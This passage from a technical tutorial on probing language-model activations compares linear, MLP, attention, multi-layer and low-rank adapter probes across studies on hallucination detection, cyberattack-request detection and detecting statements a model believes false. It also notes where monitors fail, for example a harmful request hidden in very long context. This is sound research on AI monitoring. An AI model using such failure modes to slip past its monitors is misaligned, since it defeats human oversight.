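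So the penalty leaves the number of weights at 4,096 but mostly removes the probe's ability to exploit small variations, which provides much of its capacity to memorise. The penalty can also worsen the probe's performance, because some low-variance combinations are useful. In the earlier example with shared noise, *λ* = 1 lowers the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88, and a very large *λ* lowers it to 0.76. Researchers therefore usually choose *λ* by testing several values on held-out examples.

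### When no linear probe can beat guessing

A linear probe can do no better than the best constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves this for the expected value of any convex loss, including log loss and squared error. The proof was part of developing a method to erase a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible.

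If the two class means are equal, a linear probe can do no better than a constant prediction, for the same reason as in the XOR example, where both classes average (½, ½). Replacing several scores by their average cannot increase a convex loss, so a linear probe's loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. With equal means, that replacement would give the probe the same input for every example. If the means differ, a probe that starts from the best constant can always reduce its log loss by adding a small multiple of *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ to its weights.

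The theorem doesn't cover AUROC, which isn't a convex loss. Suppose every positive example has the value 0 on some coordinate, while three-quarters of the negative examples have −1 and the rest have 3. Both classes average 0, but using this coordinate as the score gives an AUROC of 0.75. Such a score is hard to find by ordinary training. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the class means are equal in the training data, a fully trained logistic probe gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on those data is exactly 0.5.

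Means that are equal overall can still differ within a subgroup. He et al. used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes from a medical model's activations for chest X-rays, but they could still detect who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. In the Berlin Wall example, dates that are too early and dates that are too late cancel out in the average. If a researcher removes the early dates, a linear probe can tell the late ones from the correct ones.

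### How much of a real signal is linear

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared ways of detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and three datasets with between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. The examples were paired, so the models read factual and hallucinated answers from the datasets and didn't write their own. For each of the nine combinations, Lee and colleagues probed the last token at the layer that worked best. These are the average AUROCs:

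| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with L2 regularisation | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

Shrinkage blends the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity, which has much the same effect as *λ* in the formula above. It closes 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the best probe. The information missing from the difference of means is therefore mostly linear too, and a probe can read it by accounting for correlations in the noise between coordinates.

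Lee and colleagues report that their regularised probe equals or beats twelve more complicated alternatives. Eleven of these scored between 0.680 and 0.890 within a single dataset. The twelfth is a method for transferring between datasets, so they could not score it this way. This is not very strong evidence against complex probes in general, because they built the alternatives to test particular geometric ideas, and several discard most of the activation. An ordinary MLP probe with 256 hidden units is a better test, and on the same activations it scored within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine combinations.

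The strength of the penalty mattered more than the type of probe. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, logistic regression scored 0.935 with a weak penalty and 0.957 with a penalty a thousand times stronger. An MLP scored 0.950, so a researcher who compared it only with the weakly penalized regression might have concluded that the signal was partly nonlinear.

The fall to 0.499 is expected from the theorem. Removing the mean difference direction from the training activations makes the class means equal, so the best linear probe is a constant. The same would happen with any target in any model, even if the activations also held a perfect XOR code for hallucinations. Lee and colleagues present the fall as evidence that the mean difference is necessary for detection, but it doesn't show whether the activations hold a nonlinear signal. The evidence against such a signal is the MLP's failure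 to improve on the linear probe.

The other directions can still be useful despite the fall to chance. When Lee and colleagues added four of them to the mean difference, the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.891. Similarly, in the example with shared noise, the second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself but helps when combined with the first.

Lee and colleagues also centred the activations using the true labels, which gave 0.503, again as the theorem predicts. This procedure is even less suitable for ruling out a nonlinear signal. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that an erasure method that uses the true labels can make the target easier for a nonlinear probe to predict.

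Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to paired examples. In a small pilot, they applied the mean difference from paired examples to 817 answers written by a Qwen model. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, and the mean difference for the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the one from paired examples. The directions for the three datasets were also close to perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, whereas two halves of one dataset, split by question topic, had a similarity of 0.85. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. This is possible, but the probes may also partly detect a writing style, because both halves of a dataset share the way its false answers were written.

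### Why models represent so much linearly

A linear probe takes only a weighted sum of one activation, yet it can reveal a lot even though a transformer computes nonlinear functions of its input. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that this is because of how the model itself reads the residual stream.

The clearest case is the output matrix, which produces next-token predictions. It has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the sum of the final activation's entries, weighted by that row. The matrix therefore acts as many thousands of linear probes, and training forces the model to represent whatever determines the next token in a form those probes can read. Attention is similarly constrained. Once a head's attention weights are computed, it multiplies the attended tokens' activations by fixed matrices and adds the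 results to the current token's vector, so what it copies is also a linear function of the activations.

Saurez and colleagues prove that if a linear reader with weights *w* extracts a feature, two activations with the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*. The part of the activation that affects the reading therefore lies in the same subspace in every context. The token "Paris" and the phrase "the city of the Eiffel Tower" may produce very different activations, but if the reader gives the same output for both, their components along *w* must be equal.

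In another experiment, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the output matrix that normally reads its activations linearly. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the activations that fed the MLP reached only about 20%, where guessing would give about 1%. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, a solution that other researchers have found in models trained on modular arithmetic, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. The failed probes suggest that gradient descent alone doesn't guarantee linear representations, which an earlier theory attributes to next-word prediction and gradient descent.

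The theorem applies only to features that Saurez and colleagues call communicable, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. By their definition, a linear reader can decode these features. So the theorem describes their geometry but doesn't show that any particular feature, such as the truth of a statement, is one of them. A model can also use information without reading it linearly. The MLP inside each layer can combine coordinates nonlinearly, so it could read an XOR code that the output matrix could not. Attention selects tokens by multiplying two activations, and Saurez and colleagues say that features used only in this way may not follow their rule. They also leave open when a feature has a single direction and when it needs several.

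Another limit appears when a target depends on how two things relate. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a sum of concept vectors cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose that models bind each item to its role, such as "second in the sequence" or "subject of the sentence", and add up the bound pairs. For simple sentences like "the actor will see the chef", approximations of this form captured more than 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models. Linear probes could identify which occupation was the subject and which was the object.

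But if an activation is the sum of one vector for the subject and one for the object, no linear probe can tell whether the two are the same. Suppose all occupations are equally common as subjects, and equally common as objects, whether or not the two match. Then the average subject vector and the average object vector are the same in both classes, so the class means are equal and the theorem rules out any linear probe. A linear probe can detect the match only if the model has compared the two words and written the result into the residual stream.

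## Nonlinear probes and probes that read more tokens and layers

A probe with a hidden layer can tell whether a sentence's subject and object have the same occupation, even if the activation is just the sum of a subject vector and an object vector. Suppose there are ten occupations, each with its own subject vector and object vector, and all twenty vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. One hidden unit adds the activation's components along the two vectors for "actor", subtracts 1, and sets negative results to 0. It outputs 1 if the subject and object are both actors and 0 otherwise. Ten such units, one for each occupation, detect every match.

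Adding a hidden layer lets a probe compute nonlinear functions of the same activation. This helps when the activation contains the information needed to work out the answer, but that information still has to be combined. A probe can also read other tokens or layers, which helps when the answer, or the information needed to work it out, is easier to read there. Both changes leave the model frozen.

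### The MLP probe

An MLP probe with one hidden layer of *m* units computes

*u*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ·*h* + *c*ᵢ) for each unit *i*

score = *v*₁*u*₁ + *v*₂*u*₂ + … + *v*ₘ*u*ₘ + *b*

where *h* is the activation. Each hidden unit is a linear probe with its negative scores set to 0, and the output is a linear probe on the hidden units. Without the step that removes negative scores, the whole formula would reduce to a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. For an activation with *d* coordinates, the probe has *m*(*d* + 2) + 1 parameters. With 256 hidden units and 4,096 coordinates that is 1,049,089, against 4,097 for a linear probe.

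An MLP probe with two ReLU hidden units can reproduce any linear probe, because any number *s* equals max(0, *s*) − max(0, −*s*). The best MLP probe for an activation is therefore at least as good as the best linear probe, and when an MLP scores lower on new examples, the cause is how it was trained.

### Where the hidden layer adds little

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared a linear probe with an MLP on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were quantized to save memory, with each weight stored at a low precision of 4 bits. The probes read the last token of a true or false answer from one of four datasets. The MLP had two hidden layers and about a million parameters, but its AUROC was within 0.01 of the linear probe's in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was 0.925 against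 0.915, for a Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Each dataset had only 400 examples, 80 of them for testing, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of one or two hundredths, though it would have caught a large one. The MLP's million parameters did little harm even with only 280 training examples, probably because dropout, weight decay and a short training run kept its effective capacity far below its parameter count.

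On one dataset, a set of simple facts that Aiersilan generated from templates, the MLP was 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe, although both had an AUROC of almost exactly 1. For Llama, the linear probe ranked practically every true answer above every false one but classified only 93% correctly, because the cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place. The MLP was more accurate because its cut-off was better placed, not because it had extra information.

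Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that MLPs did clearly worse than linear probes at a related task, predicting whether a model's answer to a question is correct. Kale measured calibration error by sorting the predictions into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers in each band. For factual questions that the model had already answered, the calibration error was 0.10 for logistic regression and 0.33 for an MLP with one hidden layer. The MLP also did worse on logic and mathematics, and when the probes read the activation before the model answered.

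Kale attributes this to overfitting, which is plausible with 600 training examples. These numbers don't establish the further conclusion that the information is largely linear. A probe that pushes all its probabilities towards 0 and 1 has a high calibration error even if it ranks the examples perfectly, and the comparison gives no AUROC for the MLPs. The result is a good reason not to trust an MLP's probabilities when labels are scarce.

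### Where it helps, unreliably

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent gain for an MLP. Its probes read a model's activations at the end of a question, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether the model would succeed. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model whose reasoning effort users can set to low, medium or high. For mathematics, success meant that the most common of five answers was right, and for programming, that at least one of five attempts worked. In a third task, the probes predicted the share of correct answers to questions from a school mathematics competition. These predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 0 for an unrelated ordering and 1 for a perfect one.

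| Reasoning effort | Mathematics, AUROC: linear / MLP | Programming, AUROC: linear / MLP | Share correct, rank correlation: linear / MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.44 |
| High | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.40 / 0.11 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the top score at high effort, 0.76 against 0.64, as a sign that the information is still present but has become less linear. They may be right, since a model that reasons at length could succeed or fail for reasons that no single direction captures.

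The rest of the table makes it hard to be confident in the MLP's gain of 0.12 at high effort. The MLP scored below the linear probe in all three programming comparisons and all three on the share of correct answers, with the widest gap at high effort. For a small Qwen programming model, the linear probe scored 0.91 and the MLP 0.56. An MLP can copy any linear probe, so a score of 0.56 means that training went badly wrong. Training that can fall 0.35 short is a poor way to measure a gain of 0.12. The mathematics scores are also averages over three datasets, one of which is a contest with only 30 problems. The model solved 92% of the questions overall at high effort, so the contest's score may depend on a handful of failures.

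A fairer test is to choose the probe on validation data and see whether the extra option improves the test score, since picking the best test scores afterwards can make the new probe look more useful than it is. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on another nonlinear probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to represent each activation using a few of many thousands of features. The features are nonlinear functions of the activation, so a linear probe that reads them is nonlinear in the activation itself. They started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and an MLP, and 113 classification datasets. When they added probes on the autoencoder's features to the options, the new probes scored best on validation data for 14 datasets, but average performance on the test data fell slightly.

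### The Othello board

The best-known case for nonlinear probes turned out to depend on how the probes' labels were worded. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without ever seeing a board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, while an MLP probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. When they edited the activations so that the MLP probe read a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board. The model evidently used a representation of the board, and that representation seemed to be nonlinear.

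Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each piece as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes became almost perfect.

The two ways of labelling a piece differ by an XOR with the turn:

| Player to move | Piece is | Colour |
|---|---|---|
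| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Over a whole game, a black piece is "mine" about half the time, so black and white pieces both average about 0 on this coordinate. Because the class means are equal, the theorem from *LEACE* implies that no linear probe on this coordinate can predict colour better than a constant guess. A linear probe can still learn from other coordinates which squares are empty. A little over half the squares are occupied on average, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colours would get about a quarter of the board wrong. The linear probes of Li and colleagues did only slightly better.

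Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a model that represents squares as "mine" and "yours" can find legal moves with one set of weights instead of two. The first labels described the board from an onlooker's point of view, with squares marked as black or white.

How much capacity a probe needs therefore depends on how the researcher phrases the target. A probe needs a hidden layer to read "the colour of this square" but not to read "the owner of this square", even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. Likewise, in the Berlin Wall example, a linear probe can read "the date is too late" but not "the date is wrong".

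When a linear probe fails, a researcher can either relabel the data or switch to an MLP probe. Relabelling keeps the probe weak, so a success is stronger evidence about the model, but the researcher has to guess the right labels. An MLP needs no guess, and its success can hint that better labels exist, as it did for Othello. Relabelling has capacity problems too, because a researcher who tries hundreds of labellings and reports the one that worked has searched a large family of functions, even though each probe was linear.

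### Days on a circle

Some features have no single direction, however they are phrased. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. When the researchers changed an activation's position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the model worked out problems such as "two days from Monday", the model's answer changed accordingly.

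Let day number *k*, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, have the coordinates

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

A linear probe splits the circle with a straight line, so it can only separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest, such as Monday from the other six days or the weekend from the working week. An MLP probe can also separate non-neighbouring days, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday, by cutting off one day at a time.

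A linear probe also fails if its target is the day's number, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1 between Sunday and Monday, while the circle has no gap there. If all days are equally common, the best linear fit explains 66% of the variance. Its values for Tuesday (1.8) and Wednesday (2.2) are tolerable, but it gives Monday 3.0, which puts Monday after both. Two linear probes, one for each coordinate, recover the day exactly, with a formula that turns their outputs into an angle. The circle is nonlinear in the sense that one weighted sum doesn't describe it, but reading it doesn't require a hidden layer.

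### Pooling over tokens

So far every probe has read one activation. Let *h*₁ to *h*ₙ be the activations of a text's *n* tokens at one layer. A linear probe can turn them into a single score in several ways:

last token: score = *w*·*h*ₙ + *b*

mean pooling: score = (*w*·*h*₁ + *w*·*h*₂ + … + *w*·*h*ₙ)/*n* + *b*

max pooling: score = the largest of *w*·*h*₁, *w*·*h*₂, …, *w*·*h*ₙ, plus *b*

All three probes have *d* + 1 parameters. Mean pooling doesn't rely on the model to carry the information forward to the last token, but it dilutes a brief signal more as the text gets longer. If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the mean is 1 in a text of ten tokens and 0.01 in a text of a thousand.

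Max pooling keeps the signal at full strength, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the cut-off, independently of the others, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does.

An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It has two weight vectors, *q* and *v*. The vector *q* determines how much weight each token gets:

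*a*ₜ = exp(*q*·*h*ₜ) / (exp(*q*·*h*₁) + exp(*q*·*h*₂) + … + exp(*q*·*h*ₙ))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The vector *v* scores the tokens, and the probe takes the weighted average:

score = *a*₁(*v*·*h*₁) + *a*₂(*v*·*h*₂) + … + *a*ₙ(*v*·*h*ₙ) + *b*

If *q* is zero, every token has weight 1/*n*, which is mean pooling. As *q* grows, the weight concentrates on the tokens with the highest *q*·*h*ₜ. Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own *q* and *v*, and add up their results. A single head on 4,096 coordinates has 8,193 parameters, less than 1% as many as the MLP probe above. But the weights depend on the activations, so an attention probe is also a nonlinear function of them.

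EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models from Google and traced the idea to the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, where it had a minor part. The results depended heavily on the data. Mean pooling generally beat last-token probes in one group of datasets but generally lost to them in another, even though last-token probes read only one token. In the first group, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, while those with one head had mixed results. In the second group, attention probes beat mean pooling but were not clearly better than last-token probes.

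EleutherAI's attention probe included a term for a token's position, so it could have worked like a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token. It didn't reliably do so, which is another case of training failing to find a solution that the probe family could express. EleutherAI concluded that, overall, attention probes roughly match the better of the two simple methods. This helps a researcher who doesn't know in advance where in a text the information will be.

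### A million tokens

A learned weighting matters far more when texts vary greatly in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all the training prompts were short, but some test prompts had up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

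| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum for each head | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

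Mean pooling failed, as expected from the arithmetic. The attention probe's failure is more surprising, but it has the same cause. Suppose the harmful token's *q*·*h*ₜ is 10 higher than every other token's. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the harmful token gets 96% of the weight. In a text of a million tokens, it gets only 2%, because the other tokens together outweigh it. Training on short prompts gave the probe no pressure to learn a *q* that makes the difference larger.

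Taking the maximum solved this problem but caused more false alarms. A version with 20 heads wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers preferred a design that computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. A signal in one window doesn't fade as the rest of the text grows, and averaging over neighbouring tokens reduces the influence of a single odd one. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also found probes that take a maximum, and the best of them had an overall error of 2.53%.

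The probes in the second and last rows of the table have the same form and differ only in their training data. The ordinary attention probe therefore had enough capacity for long prompts but lacked training examples of them. Adding those examples made training take 22 times the resources, so a better form was worth finding.

Besides pooling differently from the linear probe, these probes pass each activation through a small MLP before the attention step, so the fall in error from 6.18% to 3.53% combines the effects of a hidden layer and of learned weights. Mean pooling already reads every token, so the attention probe's gain came from using the same tokens better.

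The larger probes also needed more care in training, because their results depended more on the random starting weights. A linear probe's log loss has no local minimum above its lowest value, so the starting weights hardly matter. The researchers trained every probe from 100 random starts. The mean-pooled linear probe had a test error of 6.4% from a typical start and 6.1% from the best one, compared with 3.8% and 1.8% for the attention probe.

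Training settings can also make linear probes perform worse than they could. On twelve ordinary datasets with Gemma-2 9B, the median AUROC of the attention probes was about 0.03 higher than that of logistic regression. The researchers also trained a linear probe with the settings they had chosen for their large probes, and its median AUROC was only 0.81, more than 0.1 below logistic regression. If they had used this probe as their only baseline, the benefit of extra capacity would have looked several times larger than it was.

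### When better pooling doesn't help

In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) studied models that read DNA instead of text. For each of four models, they compared probes on the frozen activations with published scores for versions whose weights had been adapted to the task. On promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene, the probes reached on average 95 to 100% of the adapted models' scores. On splice sites, where the cell cuts the copy and joins the pieces, the probes reached only 60 to 88%.

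Mean pooling could plausibly explain the gap in performance. A promoter can be recognized from its overall composition, but a splice site depends on a few letters at exact positions, which an average over the whole sequence might obscure. Datta and colleagues tried several alternatives, including the maximum of each coordinate, the last token and a weighted average. On the hardest splice task, with a model called HyenaDNA, the weighted average scored 0.5243 and the plain mean 0.5240. Averaging the five most prominent tokens made one probe's predictions about a quarter more sensitive to single-letter mutations, but the gap in performance remained.

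Datta and colleagues conclude that poor pooling doesn't explain the splice gap, but their evidence rules out the simple fixes more convincingly than it rules out pooling in general as the cause. The weighted average they call attention has no learned *q* and favours tokens whose activations have large norms, whether or not those tokens are relevant to splicing. A probe that learned which tokens to weight might have done better, as they acknowledge. It is equally possible that the frozen models don't compute what the splice task requires in a form that a small probe can use, in which case no choice of tokens would be enough.

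### Reading several layers

A probe can also read the same token at several layers. The simplest method trains one probe per layer and averages their outputs. A joint linear probe instead places the activations end to end and learns a weight for every coordinate of every layer:

score = *w*₁·*h*₁ + *w*₂·*h*₂ + … + *w*ₖ·*h*ₖ + *b*

where *h*₁ to *h*ₖ are now one token's activations at *k* different layers. The joint probe can do something that the average cannot, because it chooses all the weights together. If it gives layer 12 the weights *w* and layer 11 the weights −*w*, everything that the two layers share cancels out. What remains is *w* times the update that layer 12 added to the residual stream. If a strong, irrelevant signal fills both layers and the useful part is in the update, the joint probe can find it even where both single-layer probes do badly.

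In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of probe for detecting whether an assistant's latest reply contains a statement that the model believes to be false. They trained all four on the same set of about 153,000 labelled transcripts and tested them on transcripts of a different kind, in which AI agents carried out long tasks. All four probes read the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

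The linear and MLP probes read one token near the end. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe of each type for each layer and averaged the outputs. The other two probes read all the tokens of the last question and answer, and combined the layers jointly.

One of the joint probes uses covariance. For each token, it places the six activations end to end and compresses them to a vector *g*ₜ of 64 numbers. It then computes the average *ḡ* over the tokens and the covariance matrix

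*C* = the average over all tokens of (*g*ₜ − *ḡ*)(*g*ₜ − *ḡ*)ᵀ

which describes which features rise and fall together from token to token. Suppose two tokens have the values (1, 1) and (0, 0) in one text, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in another. Both texts average (½, ½), so mean pooling cannot tell them apart. The covariance between the two features is +¼ in one text and −¼ in the other. After some smoothing, the probe derives 256 features from this matrix and passes them, with the averages, to a linear classifier.

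The "axial" probe is a small transformer. It compresses every activation to 256 numbers and passes the resulting grid of tokens and layers through four blocks. In each block, information moves between tokens at the same layer and then between layers at the same token. The probe reads its score from a position at the end of the text.

On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of one another. Kimi K3, a large open model from China, was the exception:

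| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters for Kimi K3 | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | one | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP | one | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | last question and answer | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
| Axial | last question and answer | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

The number of parameters cannot explain this order, since the covariance probe does better than the MLPs with half as many. Tuning may explain some of the MLP's deficit. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on a Qwen model, and those settings ranked sixth out of 32 for the MLP on Kimi K3. The best settings would have raised the MLP's AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946 on held-out data similar to the training data. They might also have narrowed the gap on the agents' transcripts, although the joint probes scored almost 0.999 on the same held-out data.

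It is unclear why Kimi K3 is different. Its transcripts keep the model's earlier reasoning, which the other models' transcripts leave out by default. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning in the transcripts of Nemotron-3, a family of models from Nvidia, the joint probes had no advantage. The extra tokens in the test came from the last question and answer, a short query about what the agent had done and a one-word reply, so the joint probes could use only what the model had carried forward from the long task into those tokens.

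The differences were larger on held-out transcripts of the same kind as the training data. On Qwen3.5-397B, the linear probes had an AUROC of 0.925, the MLPs 0.956, and the two joint probes 0.997 and 0.998. These figures exaggerate the gap because the linear and MLP results are averages over six single-layer probes scored separately, and because the linear probes' loss was still falling at the highest learning rate tried. Even so, most of the joint probes' lead disappeared on other kinds of transcripts. Some of it may have come from regularities in how the training transcripts were put together, which higher-capacity probes can learn more easily.

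The ranking also depends on the measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe's cut-off to flag 1% of the negative examples, then counted how many positive examples it flagged. One of the joint probes did best on seven of the nine models. The MLP did best on Nemotron-3 Nano, and the linear probe did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the largest of that family.

### Whether span or nonlinearity buys more

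Adding a hidden layer usually helps a probe little when nothing else changes. At a single token and layer, Aiersilan's MLPs and those of Lee and colleagues scored within 0.01 of well-trained linear probes. The gain of 0.05 on Kimi K3 is the most convincing exception for a natural target, because the MLPs had 153,000 training examples and beat the linear probes despite poor settings. The gain can be far larger when the researcher's labels and the model's representation differ by an XOR, as in Othello.

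Reading more tokens and layers helps more, and more often, than making the probe nonlinear, but it doesn't always help. If the last token already carries the information, reading the others adds noise, as in the datasets where EleutherAI's mean-pooled probes did worse than last-token ones. If the information is elsewhere, adding a hidden layer to a probe that reads the wrong token doesn't make up for missing it. In the extreme case of a short request among a million tokens of code, the probe missed 99% of attacks with one way of combining the tokens and 3% with another.

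None of these studies fully separates the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of reading more tokens or layers. The joint probes in *Telling FIBS* are nonlinear and also read more tokens, and they aren't compared with a linear probe that has the same span. The Gemini attention probes are also nonlinear because they contain an MLP. EleutherAI's attention probes come closest to separating the effects because they have no hidden layer. With eight heads they mostly beat mean pooling, which suggests that learned token weights help on their own.

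Reading more tokens and layers is also easier to try than a nonlinear probe. Moving a linear probe to another token adds no weights, and a single attention head only doubles the number, whereas a typical MLP multiplies it by about 250 and needs more data and more careful tuning. When a linear probe on the last token fails, it therefore makes sense to try other tokens, layers and phrasings of the target before adding a hidden layer.

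## Low-rank adapters as probes

An adapter probe combines a linear probe with small adjustments to the weight matrices in the layers below it, and training fits both together to predict the target. It therefore changes the model that produces the activations, whereas MLP and attention probes only process the activations of an unchanged model.

### The adapter and its size

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices. A matrix *W* takes a vector *x* of *d*ᵢₙ numbers and returns *Wx*, a vector of *d*ₒᵤₜ numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a cheap way to fine-tune language models, freezes *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

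*W* becomes *W* + *BA*

*A* has *r* rows and *d*ᵢₙ columns, and *B* has *d*ₒᵤₜ rows and *r* columns. The rank, *r*, is usually small. With rank 1, *A* is a single row *a* and *B* is a single column *g*, so the output becomes *Wx* + (*a*·*x*)*g*. The adapter works like a linear probe on *x*, and the probe's score, *a*·*x*, sets how much of *g* to add to the output. A rank-16 adapter does this with 16 pairs of vectors.

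Each adapter has *r*(*d*ᵢₙ + *d*ₒᵤₜ) parameters. For example, a probe of Llama-3.1-8B might use rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices in every layer. The query matrix, which helps determine which tokens an attention head attends to, has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The value matrix, which helps determine what the head copies from those tokens, also has 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs, because several heads share each set of values.

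query: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

value: 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920

32 layers: 32 × (131,072 + 81,920) = 6,815,744

That is about 1% of the number of weights in the adapted matrices. It is also more than 1,600 times the 4,097 parameters of a linear probe, and 6.5 times as many as the MLP probe with 256 hidden units has. Some researchers put adapters on every weight matrix in the layers, which brings the total to about 42 million parameters.

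Training normally starts with *B* at zero, so an adapter probe begins as an ordinary linear probe on the frozen model. Since *B* can stay at zero if the adapters don't help, a score below that of a linear probe at the same layer is a failure of training, as it is with an MLP probe.

### Why an adapter differs in kind

The parameter count understates the difference. However large an MLP probe is, it receives a fixed activation and can use only what the model put there. An adapter probe's score is

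score = *w*·*h*′ + *b*

where *h*′ is the activation that the *changed* model computes. The adapters affect every layer below the readout, so they can alter what the activation contains.

Low-rank adapters can change the form of the information in an activation. In the Berlin Wall example, a linear probe failed because the activation held a signed error. Suppose an MLP inside the model has two idle hidden units. A rank-1 change to its first matrix can feed the error into one unit and minus the error into the other. The units set negative values to 0, so their sum is the size of the error. A rank-1 change to the second matrix can then write this sum to a new direction, where the linear probe can read it.

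Adapters can also bring in information from earlier in the text, such as a false date in the opening paragraph of a long email. Adapters on the query matrices can make a head at the last token attend to dates, and adapters on the value matrices can make it copy them. A readout at one token can then use information from all the preceding text.

Adapters can also draw on the model's weights. A model may have learned in training when the Berlin Wall fell but not retrieve the year while it reads a particular sentence. An adapter can trigger the retrieval by changing the model's computation. An adapter probe therefore measures the usable information in the text, for a family of functions that starts with everything the model has learned, rather than the usable information in a frozen activation.

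A practical drawback of adapter probes is that the adapters also change the answers the model writes. Someone who wants both the original answers and the probe's score has to run the model twice, once with the adapters and once without, or train the adapters so that they hardly affect the answers.

### Detecting invented names and dates

The most thorough comparison of the two methods is *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, in which Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag false details as a model writes them. They collected long answers to questions about science, law, medicine and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then picked out entities such as names, dates and citations and labelled each as supported or not, counting those it could not verify as hallucinated. For the two main models, the training set had about 25,000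 answers.

Both kinds of probe give every token a score between 0 and 1, using a linear readout 95% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B that is layer 30 of 32. The adapter probe adds LoRA adapters in all the layers before the readout.

The labels apply to whole entities, but an error may lie in a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

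probe loss = (1 − *ω*) × token loss + *ω* × span loss

The token loss is the log loss summed over all tokens, with tokens inside entities counting ten times as much as the rest. The span loss uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so one high score is enough for a hallucinated entity, while every token in a supported entity has to score low. *ω* rises from 0 to 1 during training, so training starts with a label for every token and ends by focusing on the most informative ones.

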